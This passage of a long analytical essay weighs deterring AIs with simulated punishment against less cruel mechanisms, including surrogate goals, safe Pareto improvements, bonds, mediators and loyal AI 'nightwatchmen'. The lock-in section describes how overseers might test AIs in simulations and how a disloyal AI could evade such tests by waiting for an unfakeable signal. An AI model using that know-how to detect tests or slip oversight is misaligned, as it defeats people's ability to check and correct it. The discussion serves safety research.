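The failures may also happen all at once. Exact copies that receive the same inputs make the same choice, as Dr. Evil and Dup do. Suppose the million targets are exact copies of one AI, which has a 1 per cent chance of defying the threat. The average number of AIs punished is still 10,000, but the enforcer will probably punish nobody and has a 1 per cent chance of having to punish all million.

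### Why extra copies do so much harm

A humane enforcer would run as few copies as it could. This is easy to overlook because, when a target is certain that the copies exist, the enforcer can add more copies, reduce the penalty for each, and still threaten the same total loss.

When a target doubts that the enforcer exists, making more copies of it can lower the penalty needed to deter it but greatly increase the total punishment. In the raiding game, an AI that sees one chance in 500 that anyone has copied it is deterred only by a penalty above 1,998 if there is one copy, or above about 998 if there are a million. If 1 per cent of copies defy, the expected punishment is about 20 in the game's units with one copy and about 10 million, half a million times as much, with a million copies.

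An enforcer that didn't care about suffering would have no reason to limit its simulations if they took little computing power. One that did care could let the 10,000 go without weakening the deterrent, because its mercy would be hidden. But if an AI worked out that caring enforcers would do this, it would fear only the others, and the deterrent would then depend on enforcers that were willing to hurt people.

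### Other ways for a threat to end in suffering

Some targets will defy any threat, as Anchor seemed to do in the simulated town. An enforcer that kept punishing such an agent would cause suffering without preventing anything. So would a simulator that punished AIs for making themselves unable to understand threats, in the hope of discouraging others from doing the same.

The enforcer can also punish the innocent by mistake. If it wrongly convicts 1 per cent of the 990,000 obedient targets, it punishes 9,900 innocent minds along with the 10,000 guilty ones. Better evidence can reduce this number, but threats can't deter the enforcer's own mistakes. False accusations like those in the experiments would lead to more wrongful convictions.

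A programming error could be far worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes a "near miss", in which developers almost succeed in giving an AI humane goals, but a small mistake gives it the goal of causing suffering. OpenAI once tried to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated badly, but a bug trained it to produce as many of them as it could. The same kind of bug in an automatic enforcer would spare the 10,000 offenders and punish the 990,000 AIs that had obeyed.

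If two enforcers bind themselves to incompatible demands, as in a commitment race, both may have to carry out their threats. Such accidents could be common in a large civilisation even if any two members were unlikely to clash. A thousand AIs form 499,500 pairs, so if one pair in 10,000 clashed, there would be about 50 conflicts.

Visible enforcers have an additional reason to be harsh. Like Selten's chain store, an AI might punish a minor offence severely to prove its resolve. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that dictators might inflict excessive punishments to display their power. It also notes that many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires, so an institution set up to deter could end up taking revenge. A hidden simulator has no audience in base reality to impress, but it may still punish harshly because it believes in revenge.

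An AI that doesn't mind its own pain may still care about the pain of others, so an extortionist could threaten to create other minds and torment them unless the AI gave in. This works better the more the AI cares about others. Saad lists threats among the ways simulations could cause catastrophes, and mentions that manipulative agents might run terrible simulations to make their threats believable. In his example, someone controls a population of digital workers by moving the uncooperative ones into such a simulation. This doesn't depend on Elga's reasoning, because the workers know exactly who and where they are.

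Sadists could use the same systems that a civilisation built to deter wrongdoing with simulated punishment. Saad points out that cruel people today can reach only so many victims and risk being stopped. Large simulations could fit into a small space, on computers that outsiders couldn't inspect. A hidden deterrent makes abuse harder to police, because its operators have a respectable reason to keep their simulations secret and to punish the minds inside. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that sadists also tend to be manipulative, which may help them gain power.

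In the brain race, some copies are certain to be tortured. The Philosophy Defense Force will torture its copies if they hold out, and Dr. Evil's machine will torture his if they surrender. All the copies make the same choice, so one side has to carry out its threat. The side with more copies gets its way. If the Force has 5,000 copies and Dr. Evil has 300, they all surrender and his machine tortures the 300. If he has two million instead, they all hold out and the Force tortures its 5,000.

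Even planning a threat could cause suffering. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, imagines AIs that prepare for war by simulating many possible battles in enough detail that the simulated fighters matter morally. An enforcer might similarly simulate several punishments to find out which would frighten its targets most. If the simulations were realistic enough, the enforcer would be torturing the simulated victims before it made any threat.

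### Whether simulated targets could suffer

Simulated punishment does not matter in the same way if its targets feel nothing. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of conscious beings inside an AI's own computations. For example, an AI might simulate people in great detail to predict what they would do, then delete them. Bostrom also wrote that an AI might threaten to mistreat simulated minds as blackmail, or create them to make outsiders unsure whether they themselves were simulated.

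The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer simulation of a hurricane doesn't make anything wet, so a simulation of a brain needn't produce a mind. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, answer that a simulated calculator really does calculate. A simulation keeps the pattern of information processing and discards the physical material, so a simulated mind is real if consciousness depends on the pattern, but not if it depends on living tissue. Searle's argument therefore assumes that the pattern isn't enough for consciousness, which is what it was supposed to show.

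The comparison with a hurricane also fits less well when the target is an AI, because a copy of an AI is the same program running again. If the original can suffer, the copy probably can too. The main theories that would allow a difference tie consciousness to particular hardware or to a body in physical surroundings. Under those theories, an AI that controls real machines might be conscious while its simulated copy is not.

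People disagree about whether AIs can suffer. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, flatly denies in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that they feel or suffer. He objects to Anthropic's published guidance for its model Claude, in which the company says it isn't sure whether Claude is a being whose interests matter morally. Pope Leo XIV has also denied that AIs feel joy or pain, according to Ford's *What should AI be to us?* (2026). Hoel and Aguirre say in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture, but they don't rule out artificial consciousness in general.

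Assessments of whether AIs are conscious vary widely. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) weighs the evidence under several theories. It finds strong support for consciousness in chickens and very strong support in humans, but only some of the theories support it in language models. Chandaria and colleagues' method puts the probability that current language models are conscious anywhere from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on which theories one trusts and how one reads the evidence. They stress that this range shows how sensitive the result is to assumptions, and that the true probability may lie outside it. If 10,000 targets defied a threat, these figures would imply an average of between fewer than 100 and about 8,000 conscious victims.

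A deterrent for a future civilisation would involve more advanced AIs than these. Chandaria and colleagues note that many features that theories associate with consciousness are also useful for general intelligence, so more capable AIs may be stronger candidates for consciousness. If so, the AIs that most need restraining might also be the ones an enforcer could hurt most.

Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The median respondent thought there was a 90 per cent chance that a computer system could in principle have experiences, a 20 per cent chance that such a system would exist by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. Many expected the number of digital minds to grow quickly, and the median estimate was that within five years of the first one, their collective capacity for happiness and suffering would match that of a billion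 humans. A fifth of those who answered expected digital minds' lives to be bad on balance. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably included too many people who already took digital minds seriously.

In a 2023 report, Saad estimates how likely it is that people will create conscious "large-scale" simulations, each of which models at least tens of thousands of interacting minds. He thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that such simulations will be able to contain conscious minds, provided that technological progress doesn't halt in the next century. If they can, he puts the chance that people run thousands of them without realising it at about 40 per cent, that people do so deliberately at about 60 per cent, and that nobody does so at about 25 per cent. These add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because people might do both. Overall, this implies about a 45 per cent chance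 (0.6 × 0.75) of at least tens of millions of conscious simulated minds.

Saad's figures cover simulations run for any purpose, including research and games, and he doesn't estimate how many would serve as threats. Someone who didn't know that a simulation's inhabitants could feel pain could hardly be using that pain to deter anybody. But an enforcer running a simulation as a test could make the same mistake, and might switch off or penalise targets that it took for unfeeling programs.

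Suffering may not be the only thing that matters morally. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that debate about whether AIs can feel has obscured a more direct route to their moral status. If that is right, an enforcer might wrong a target that felt nothing. On a related question, Caviola and Saad's respondents gave a median estimate of a 10 per cent chance that a computer system with no experiences could still be better or worse off in a way that mattered morally.

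### Threats among the causes of astronomical suffering

Punishing ten thousand victims would be a terrible crime but not an s-risk, which involves suffering on an astronomical scale. In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) requires the suffering to exceed all current suffering by several orders of magnitude, and says that even factory farming doesn't qualify. People killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. If threats failed to deter 1 per cent of targets, an enforcer would have to run seven trillion targets to punish that many minds.

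Limits on computing power might not prevent the simulated punishment of trillions of minds. About 100 billion people have lived, and Bostrom's hypothetical planet-sized computer could simulate all their minds in a second, so simulating seven trillion human-sized minds would take it little time. Advanced AIs might need far more computing power than human minds, but a civilisation might also have many such computers.

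Writers on s-risks take threats seriously but don't clearly rank them first. The Center on Long-Term Risk and Baumann both divide s-risks into incidental risks, where suffering is a side effect, agential risks, where someone causes it on purpose, and natural risks, such as wild animal suffering. Threats are a type of agential risk.

The Center on Long-Term Risk lists conflict between AIs as one of three ways AIs might deliberately create suffering. It reasons that AIs would have an incentive to avoid such conflicts because everyone would end up worse off, but that rational humans have the same incentive and still go to war. Preventing AI conflict is one of its main areas of work, partly because few other people work on it. It also thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction.

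Baumann briefly mentions threats that one side in an escalating war might make to force the other to yield. He considers natural s-risks less worrying than the other kinds but otherwise leaves open how likely or severe each kind is. He also cautions that all his examples together might account for only a small part of the danger.

Tomasik's four scenarios for future suffering are the spread of wild animals to other planets, simulations of conscious beings, useful programs that happen to suffer, and unforeseen developments. He doesn't list threats, though the simulated battles he describes come from conflict. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that colonising space would increase suffering, and his reasons mostly don't involve a wish to cause harm.

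Indifference is enough for suffering to arise as a side effect, and indifference is common, while suffering from threats requires an enemy and a failed negotiation. But threats could be worse when they do occur, because the threatener wants the outcome to be as bad as possible in the target's eyes. The owner of a factory farm would usually accept a painless method that was equally cheap, but a painless version of a threat would defeat its purpose. If the target cares about suffering, the threatener has a reason to look for the most efficient way to produce it.

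### Whether such a threat could be right

Kavka and Lewis's defence of intending to retaliate relies on the intention probably never being carried out. An enforcer that runs a million targets and expects 1 per cent of them to defy it can't use this defence, because it expects its policy to hurt about 10,000 minds. If hurting them is wrong, adopting the policy is wrong too.

Dup has never hurt anyone, which weakens any defence by the enforcer that the offenders deserve their punishment. He came into existence shortly before he read the letter, he remembers crimes that another man committed, and the battlestation he refuses to surrender is a replica. He does believe that he is about to destroy the Earth, and many legal systems punish people for attempts that could never have succeeded. But those systems don't usually create the offender and give him his murderous desires and his weapon. A simulator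 that copies a dangerous AI does all of these, and then blames the copy for doing what it was designed to do.

Others would judge the deterrent by its results. Suppose that an AI has a 10 per cent chance of raiding its neighbours if nothing deters it and a 1 per cent chance under the threat, and that a raid would make *V* victims each suffer as much as one punished copy. The threat then spares 0.09*V* victims on average, while the enforcer punishes 10,000 copies, so the threat reduces suffering overall only if *V* is above about 111,000. If the same simulations deter a hundred real AIs, *V* only has to be above about 1,100, and a raid on an inhabited planet could easily have more victims than that.

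This calculation leaves out the simulated neighbours. If they are conscious and the enforcer lets the raids go ahead, the 10,000 simulated raids produce 10,000*V* victims. Even with a hundred real AIs to deter, this spares only 9*V* victims in base reality, and no value of *V* can justify the trade because both totals are proportional to it. The enforcer would have to stop each simulation before the attack, as Nelson's friendly AI would, or use neighbours that only appeared to suffer.

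The calculation also assumes that the simulations cause the good behaviour. The Philosophy Defense Force can claim this, because Dr. Evil reads its letter. But an AI in base reality would usually have behaved the same if a hidden simulator had never run anything, so on an ordinary view of cause and effect, that simulator has hurt 10,000 minds for no benefit. The simulator might reply that its decision is linked to those of many similar simulators, so it is in effect deciding for all of them. But then it must also count the suffering that all of them cause.

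Whether creating the copies is good overall also depends on how happiness is weighed against suffering. Suppose that the 990,000 obedient copies each have a life worth 1, and the 10,000 defiant ones each have a life worth −50. Under classical utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, the total is 490,000, so creating them all is good even before counting any raids that the threat prevents. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes several views that imply otherwise. According to the Asymmetry, creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral, so the total is at best −500,000. Other views give suffering more weight than happiness, or give the worst suffering absolute priority, so that no amount of happiness could outweigh it.

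Suffering-focused views don't necessarily rule out the deterrent. Someone who cares only about minimising torment should accept the torture of 10,000 copies if this reliably saves 20,000 others from torture. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to torture one being for the sake of others would still refuse. In practice, the first person might refuse too, because it is hard to be confident that the deterrent would save anyone.

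The trade-off can also be between different kinds of disaster. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers astronomical suffering and extinction together partly because measures against one may make the other more likely. A deterrent that torments simulated copies for as long as a civilisation lasts might prevent a war that would end that civilisation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) criticises discussions of the future that consider only extinction and utopia, since a civilisation can survive and still contain enormous suffering. Whether someone would accept such a deterrent might depend on whether they gave priority to survival or to preventing the worst suffering.

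Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating AIs that threaten humanity and mistreating AIs that deserve moral consideration. Punishing simulated AIs would reduce the first danger by increasing the second. Suleyman has the opposite worry, that treating AIs as if they might have feelings and rights will make them much harder to control.

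An enforcer that wrongly believes the targets of its simulated punishment can't suffer may torture thousands of minds without knowing it, which is worse than wrongly believing they can suffer and giving up one way of frightening them. How much it would lose by being cautious depends on whether a less cruel deterrent could keep the peace.

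## Ways to secure cooperation with less suffering

A deterrent need not rely on pain. An enforcer could switch a copy off, withhold a reward it was expecting, take away its resources or cut it off from trade.

### Penalties without pain

In Nelson's coin example, threatening to shut AIXI off is enough to secure its cooperation, because an AI that wants only reward has as much reason to avoid shutdown as another agent has to avoid torture.

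Nelson also tried to ensure that nobody would have to do anything cruel to keep such a promise. In November 2007 he published an "Open Promise" on the blog where he later posted *Adam Elga on deterrence*. Anyone who makes it promises that, once a friendly AI exists, they will ask it to find the best promise they could have made beforehand, and then keep that promise. Keeping it must take no more than about one hundred-thousandth of their resources, and having committed to it must improve humanity's prospects by at least one part in 100,000, for example by reducing the chance of destruction from 50 per cent to below 49.9995 per cent. If the AI finds no such promise, they don't have to do anything.

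The Open Promise exempts everyone from acts that they or their society find blatantly unethical. Nelson gives the example that nobody would have to break a future rule against inflicting pain on simulated beings. A rogue AI that reads this has little reason to fear torture from Nelson's friends. It may even wonder whether they would switch off a mind that wanted to keep living. It also has to work out which promise a friendly AI would choose, and so what it must do to avoid a penalty.

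An enforcer that worried about killing a copy could save it and restart it later somewhere it could do no harm. But a target that expected this would have less to lose by refusing to cooperate.

Painless penalties also have an upper limit. Suppose an AI's own share of energy is worth 1 to it, and a theft would raise its total to 1 + *k*. An enforcer that can only take things away can't leave it with less than nothing. If *q* is the AI's credence that it is in a simulation whose operator would take everything from a thief, it should obey when 1 > (1 − *q*)(1 + *k*), or

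*q* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

To prevent a theft worth a tenth of the AI's share, *q* must be above one in eleven, and to prevent one that would double its share, *q* must be above one half. A humane simulator could therefore discourage small thefts, or restrain an AI that already had nearly all it wanted, but it would probably not stop a conqueror that always wanted more. Matolcsi's payments have a similar limit, since the reward must be worth more than the AI gives up. Torture has no such limit, because it can make an AI's existence worse than nothing.

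Exclusion doesn't depend on *q*, because the AI's neighbours impose it in base reality by refusing to deal with a thief. Honest agents in Ng and Shen's market benefited from being able to drop their trading partners. But exclusion deters only an AI that needs partners, and an AI that has just taken everybody's energy may not need them.

### Surrogate goals

A potential victim can also try to change what a threat would destroy by adopting a surrogate goal, an added, harmless goal that draws threats away from what the agent really values. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this approach in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann introduced the term "surrogate goal" the following year in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

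Suppose an AI looks after a colony of conscious minds. A stronger neighbour demands 10 units of energy and threatens to torment the colony if the AI refuses. Carrying out the threat would use 5 units of the neighbour's energy, and the AI would find the torment as bad as losing 100 units. The AI gives in to such threats 60 per cent of the time. On average, the neighbour gains 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5, or 4 units, and the AI loses the equivalent of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100, or 46 units.

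Now suppose the AI seals a brass disc inside an asteroid and rewrites its goals so that it cares as much about the disc as about the colony. Digging out and melting the disc would take 4.9 units of energy. The neighbour will prefer to threaten the disc, because this takes slightly less energy and the AI is just as likely to give in. The neighbour's average gain rises to 4.04. The AI's average loss, measured by its original goals, falls from 46 to 6, because the neighbour now destroys only a disc when it carries out a threat.

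The AI hands over its energy as often as before. It also still responds to threats that protect others, unlike an AI that ignores every threat. If Dr. Evil and his duplicate cared enough about such a disc, the Philosophy Defense Force could threaten to melt Dup's disc rather than to torture him.

For this to work in a simulation, the AI must care about simulated discs, but losing them must not cause it anguish, or the penalty would be another kind of torture. Designers would need to create a goal that influenced the AI's choices without making it suffer, and they would struggle to confirm that they had done so while people disagree about whether AIs feel anything.

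The neighbour must also believe that the AI really cares about the disc. If it has doubts, it will threaten the colony. DiGiovanni suggests that the AI can compensate by making the harmless threat cheaper to carry out. But this can make extortion more profitable, as *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) shows with a model of the ransom. Let *T* be what the target loses if the threatener carries out the threat, *C* what the threatener loses, and *α* a number from 0 to 1 for how credible the threat is. Without a deal, the two sides expect to lose *αT* and *αC*. The Nash bargaining solution sets the ransom *R* to maximise (*αT* − *R*)(*αC* + *R*), which gives

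*R* = *α*(*T* − *C*)/2.

If *T* is 100, *C* is 50 and *α* is 0.4, the ransom is 10. A surrogate goal that reduced *C* to 10 would raise the ransom to 18.

The target may also receive more threats. Someone who would never torment a colony might be willing to melt a disc. The AI could discourage this by making the disc harder to reach, but its enemies might then go back to threatening the colony. To get the balance right, it has to know how attractive its enemies find each threat. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann identifies this kind of private information as a key obstacle.

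### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) looks for changes that are Pareto improvements however the parties would otherwise have behaved. It gives the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army or just the country's leader. An army always does better than a leader alone, so by default both commissions will send armies, and if both demand the desert, there will be a war.

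The countries could instead tell their commissions to send only leaders, but to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The table gives each side's payoffs.

| Choices | With armies | Leaders only: as the commissions see it | Leaders only: what the countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| One demands, the other yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
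| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same dilemma as before, so they should make the same demands, but a clash no longer harms anyone. Each country's instruction takes effect only if the other country gives a matching one, because an unarmed country would lose 5 against an armed one.

This reasoning assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The countries don't need to agree on how likely war was. If each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the countries would have gone to war one time in 16. The change then raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If war was more likely than that, the countries gain more.

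### Whether both sides would accept the change

Making conflict harmless can encourage the parties to demand more. In the earlier example, two AIs can each demand 60 per cent of a resource, and if both do, the resulting war leaves each with 10. An AI that thinks its rival has more than a one in four chance of making the demand will hold back. If they agree to replace war with a harmless contest that leaves each with 40, demanding 60 becomes the better choice unless the rival is certain to demand it too. Both AIs will therefore make the demand and end up with 40 each, when they could have had 50 each if both had held back.

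DiGiovanni therefore expects AIs to take part only if doing so won't lead rivals to demand more. One possible condition is "participation independence", under which an AI demands what it would have demanded if its rival had refused to take part. A stricter condition, "foreknowledge independence", requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the rival would refuse. Suppose an AI demands 60 per cent from everyone because it expects most rivals to take part, but would have demanded 50 per cent from a particular rival if it had known that rival would refuse. It satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. Researchers haven't settled which condition AIs would insist on.

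An AI will also be more careful if it adopts a surrogate goal before it makes its demands, because it then stands to lose something it cares about. If it makes its demands first, knowing that its enemies will later threaten only a disc, it has no such reason to be careful. Developers could also rule out the method by accident. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI is forbidden to change its values without human approval, so it could never adopt a surrogate goal if a war between AIs killed everyone who could approve the change.

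AIs that failed to adopt surrogate goals in time might still limit the damage if negotiations broke down. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that make their usual demands, but can "renegotiate" if the result would be bad for everyone. In DiGiovanni's example, one AI demands half the influence over the values of a successor. Its rival demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they would still fail to agree and would each try to seize power, but neither would use the device. They might also honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one, though this would recreate the problem with simulated punishment if the simulated soldiers could suffer.

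Payments can make agreement possible in many more cases. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), the players first play a harmless "token game", whose result determines what they do in the real one. For example, in a game of chicken, two drivers might get 3 each if both swerve and lose 9 each if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The drivers agree that if both "dare" (choose not to swerve) in the token game, they will swerve in the real one and pay 12 each to an outside investor. Each then gets 3 and pays 12, losing 9 as in a crash, so they have as much reason to be careful as before. The investor buys the right to these payments beforehand. If each driver dares one time in six, both will dare one time in 36 and owe the investor 24 between them, so the right is worth two-thirds of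 a unit, which the drivers share.

This is possible in almost every game in which one side's gain isn't always the other's loss, as long as the investor thinks a crash is possible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. Improvements were possible much more often when the players could pay each other. But payments gave them more to disagree about when there were several improvements, and AIs that can't agree on one of two improvements may end up with neither.

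### Surrogate goals in language models

The first experiments with surrogate goals in language models appeared in April 2026. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* used 101 scenarios involving threats. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to pay for spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers wanted each model to be exactly as likely to give in to the second threat as it had originally been to the first.

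Explaining the idea in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples, was best at making responses to surrogate threats match responses to ordinary ones. A three-step procedure did almost as well. The model first checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites the threat as an ordinary one, then responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation, where nothing shows that the original threat was harmless.

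The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. The researchers wrote 1,216 other scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. A model that took the surrogate goal too literally might, for example, campaign against artists who burned banknotes. The procedure changed the models' choices in these scenarios by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning.

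The experiments used old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and only let them give in or refuse. Before the researchers told them not to, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The threats were also scripted, so the experiments can't show whether an extortionist would choose to threaten the surrogate. DiGiovanni has found newer models mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, although they can help with some of the research.

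### Contracts and mediators

Contracts and mediators can make breaking an agreement unprofitable, while surrogate goals make failed threats less harmful. In the original raiding game, an AI can gain at most 2 by breaking the peace. If every AI deposits a bond of slightly more than 2 with a trusted third party, and loses it if it raids, restraint is its best choice whatever its neighbours do. If the third party detects only 80 per cent of raids, the bond must be above 2.5, which is still far less than the loss of 40 that Habdank's hidden simulator had to threaten.

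The third party must be able to tell whether an AI has kept its word. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies token games with commitments that others can verify afterwards. The players agree in advance what they will do after each result, so an enforcer needs only to compare what they did with what they promised, without reading their minds or predicting their behaviour.

A mediator can prevent a raid without a bond. Suppose each AI may let the mediator act for it. If both do, the mediator raids neither and each gets 3. If only one does, the mediator raids the other on its behalf. An AI whose neighbour has delegated gets 3 by delegating, 1 by raiding and 0 by showing restraint. If its neighbour raids, it gets 1 by delegating or raiding, and 0 by showing restraint. If its neighbour shows restraint without delegating, it gets 5 by delegating or raiding, and 3 by showing restraint. Whatever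 the neighbour does, delegating is never worse than raiding or showing restraint.

Contracts and mediation worked best in the CoopEval experiments. But an AI strong enough to rob everybody at once could also rob whoever held the bonds, and it would have no reason to hand its decisions to a mediator. A dishonest mediator could favour one side, as the cheating organisation did in the simulated town. Making AIs easier to inspect helps honest partners, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that it may also make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive.

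Contracts also work badly over long distances. Forethought gives the example of a deal between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl will use some of his resources to create as much pleasure as possible, which Andy values, and in return Andy will run copies of Earl. From a distance, Earl can't easily tell what Andy's computers are doing. Even if he could, news that Andy had cheated would take about two million years to arrive, and Earl would have kept his side of the bargain all that time.

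Delay also weakens the threat of retaliation. Suppose an AI cares one part in a million less about each year than about the year before. A penalty that arrives two million years from now then has about 14 per cent of its weight, so it must be about seven times as large to deter equally well. If the news takes two million years to travel and the punishing fleet takes another two million, the penalty must be about 55 times as large.

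### A nightwatchman in every colony

Forethought's superintelligent nightwatchman would avoid the delay by travelling with the colonists. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which does little more than protect people and property. The nightwatchman would stop any spacecraft from leaving the colony without another nightwatchman on board. It could also enforce contracts such as Earl and Andy's, if both of them asked it to.

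The nightwatchman would enforce its bans on theft, destroying the universe and creating astronomical suffering. It would also stop colonies from wasting huge amounts of energy racing to claim new stars. Otherwise, colonists could govern themselves as they liked.

The nightwatchman has to stop these acts beforehand because even a very low failure rate would be too high. Suppose settlers occupy a billion galaxies with a million inhabited star systems each, and only one system in a billion ever turns rogue. There would still be about a million rogue systems. A deterrent that persuaded 99.9 per cent of them to behave would leave a thousand, and one might be enough to destroy everything. The same reasoning applies to the nightwatchmen, and Forethought accepts that they would need to be perfectly reliable, which no computer system is today. It thinks backups, error correction and mathematically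 verified software may eventually achieve this.

Rules can be enforced in base reality without hurting anybody, for example by preventing a spacecraft from leaving. To enforce the ban on astronomical suffering, the nightwatchman would also have to inspect how colonists used their computers. That ban would presumably cover tormenting trillions of simulated minds to deter somebody else.

Varying the nightwatchmen's design would guard against a shared bug, but it would increase the chance that at least one was faulty. Forethought also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. A disaster in one galaxy could not spread to the others, but nothing would prevent suffering within that galaxy. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only their narrow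 code.

### Keeping rules for millions of years

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that such guarantees may be achievable with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. An institution run by such AIs could pursue a chosen set of values for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

The institution would first have to preserve its rules exactly. A written law becomes ambiguous as the world changes, but the institution could store an AI that understood the law's purpose and restart it to judge each new case. To guard against damage to the stored AI, the institution could keep many copies and follow the majority. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of an error, the majority of five will be wrong about once in 100,000 cases. If the copies were kept in different places, some would also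 survive a local disaster.

The AIs that carried out the rules would have to remain loyal, but they would also need to learn about the world, which could gradually change their values. The institution could regularly reset them to an earlier state, have them supervise one another, or have several copies with slightly different experiences vote on decisions. Forethought also proposes testing them in simulations of high-stakes situations, where an AI would be unsure whether it was being tested. Simulated punishment relies on the same kind of uncertainty, but an AI that failed one of these tests could lose its job rather than be made to suffer.

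A disloyal AI might still look for a signal that the testers couldn't fake. For example, it could wait for the solution to a mathematical problem that was too hard for them to solve but easy for it to check. The institution would therefore also have to examine the AIs' internal reasoning, or supervise an AI whenever such a signal appeared.

Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. If it began with overwhelming military and economic power, it could build far more loyal AIs than there were potential rebels, and in the extreme case assign a loyal AI to watch each potential rebel. Forethought is most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, especially if it were willing to stop progressing. It also thinks it more likely than not that a society could last for a trillion years, unless it met aliens.

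These methods would preserve bad rules as well as good ones. Taylor's prisoners could have escaped their hell if enough of them had rebelled, but an enforcer with a loyal guard for each prisoner wouldn't need the prisoners to cooperate. An institution that feared any change in its values might even ban the philosophical arguments that could expose its mistakes. And if its AIs were conscious, constantly resetting and testing them might itself be a moral catastrophe, as Forethought acknowledges.

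One protection would be to fix how the rules could change instead of fixing all the rules. An institution might allow changes only through a democratic vote or careful moral reflection. It could also begin with rules meant to last a few decades and extend them as people became more confident. Rival groups might jointly design an AI to enforce a compromise, which would remove the temptation to break it later. But the institution would have to be hard enough to change that a hostile group couldn't rewrite the rules, without being so hard to change that it kept the founders' mistakes.

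### How far each kind of enforcement reaches

A nightwatchman can act at once, but only where someone has installed it. It can't restrain aliens, or colonists who left before the rule existed. If voters on Earth changed the law, a colony two million light years away would go on enforcing the old one for two million years.

Simulated punishment could deter an AI anywhere in the universe without anything having to travel there, because the AI might suspect that it is in a simulation. In principle, this includes an alien AI that had never heard of humans. The penalty could follow within seconds, so even an impatient AI would have reason to fear it. But unlike a nightwatchman, simulated punishment can't stop an AI that is sure its world is real.
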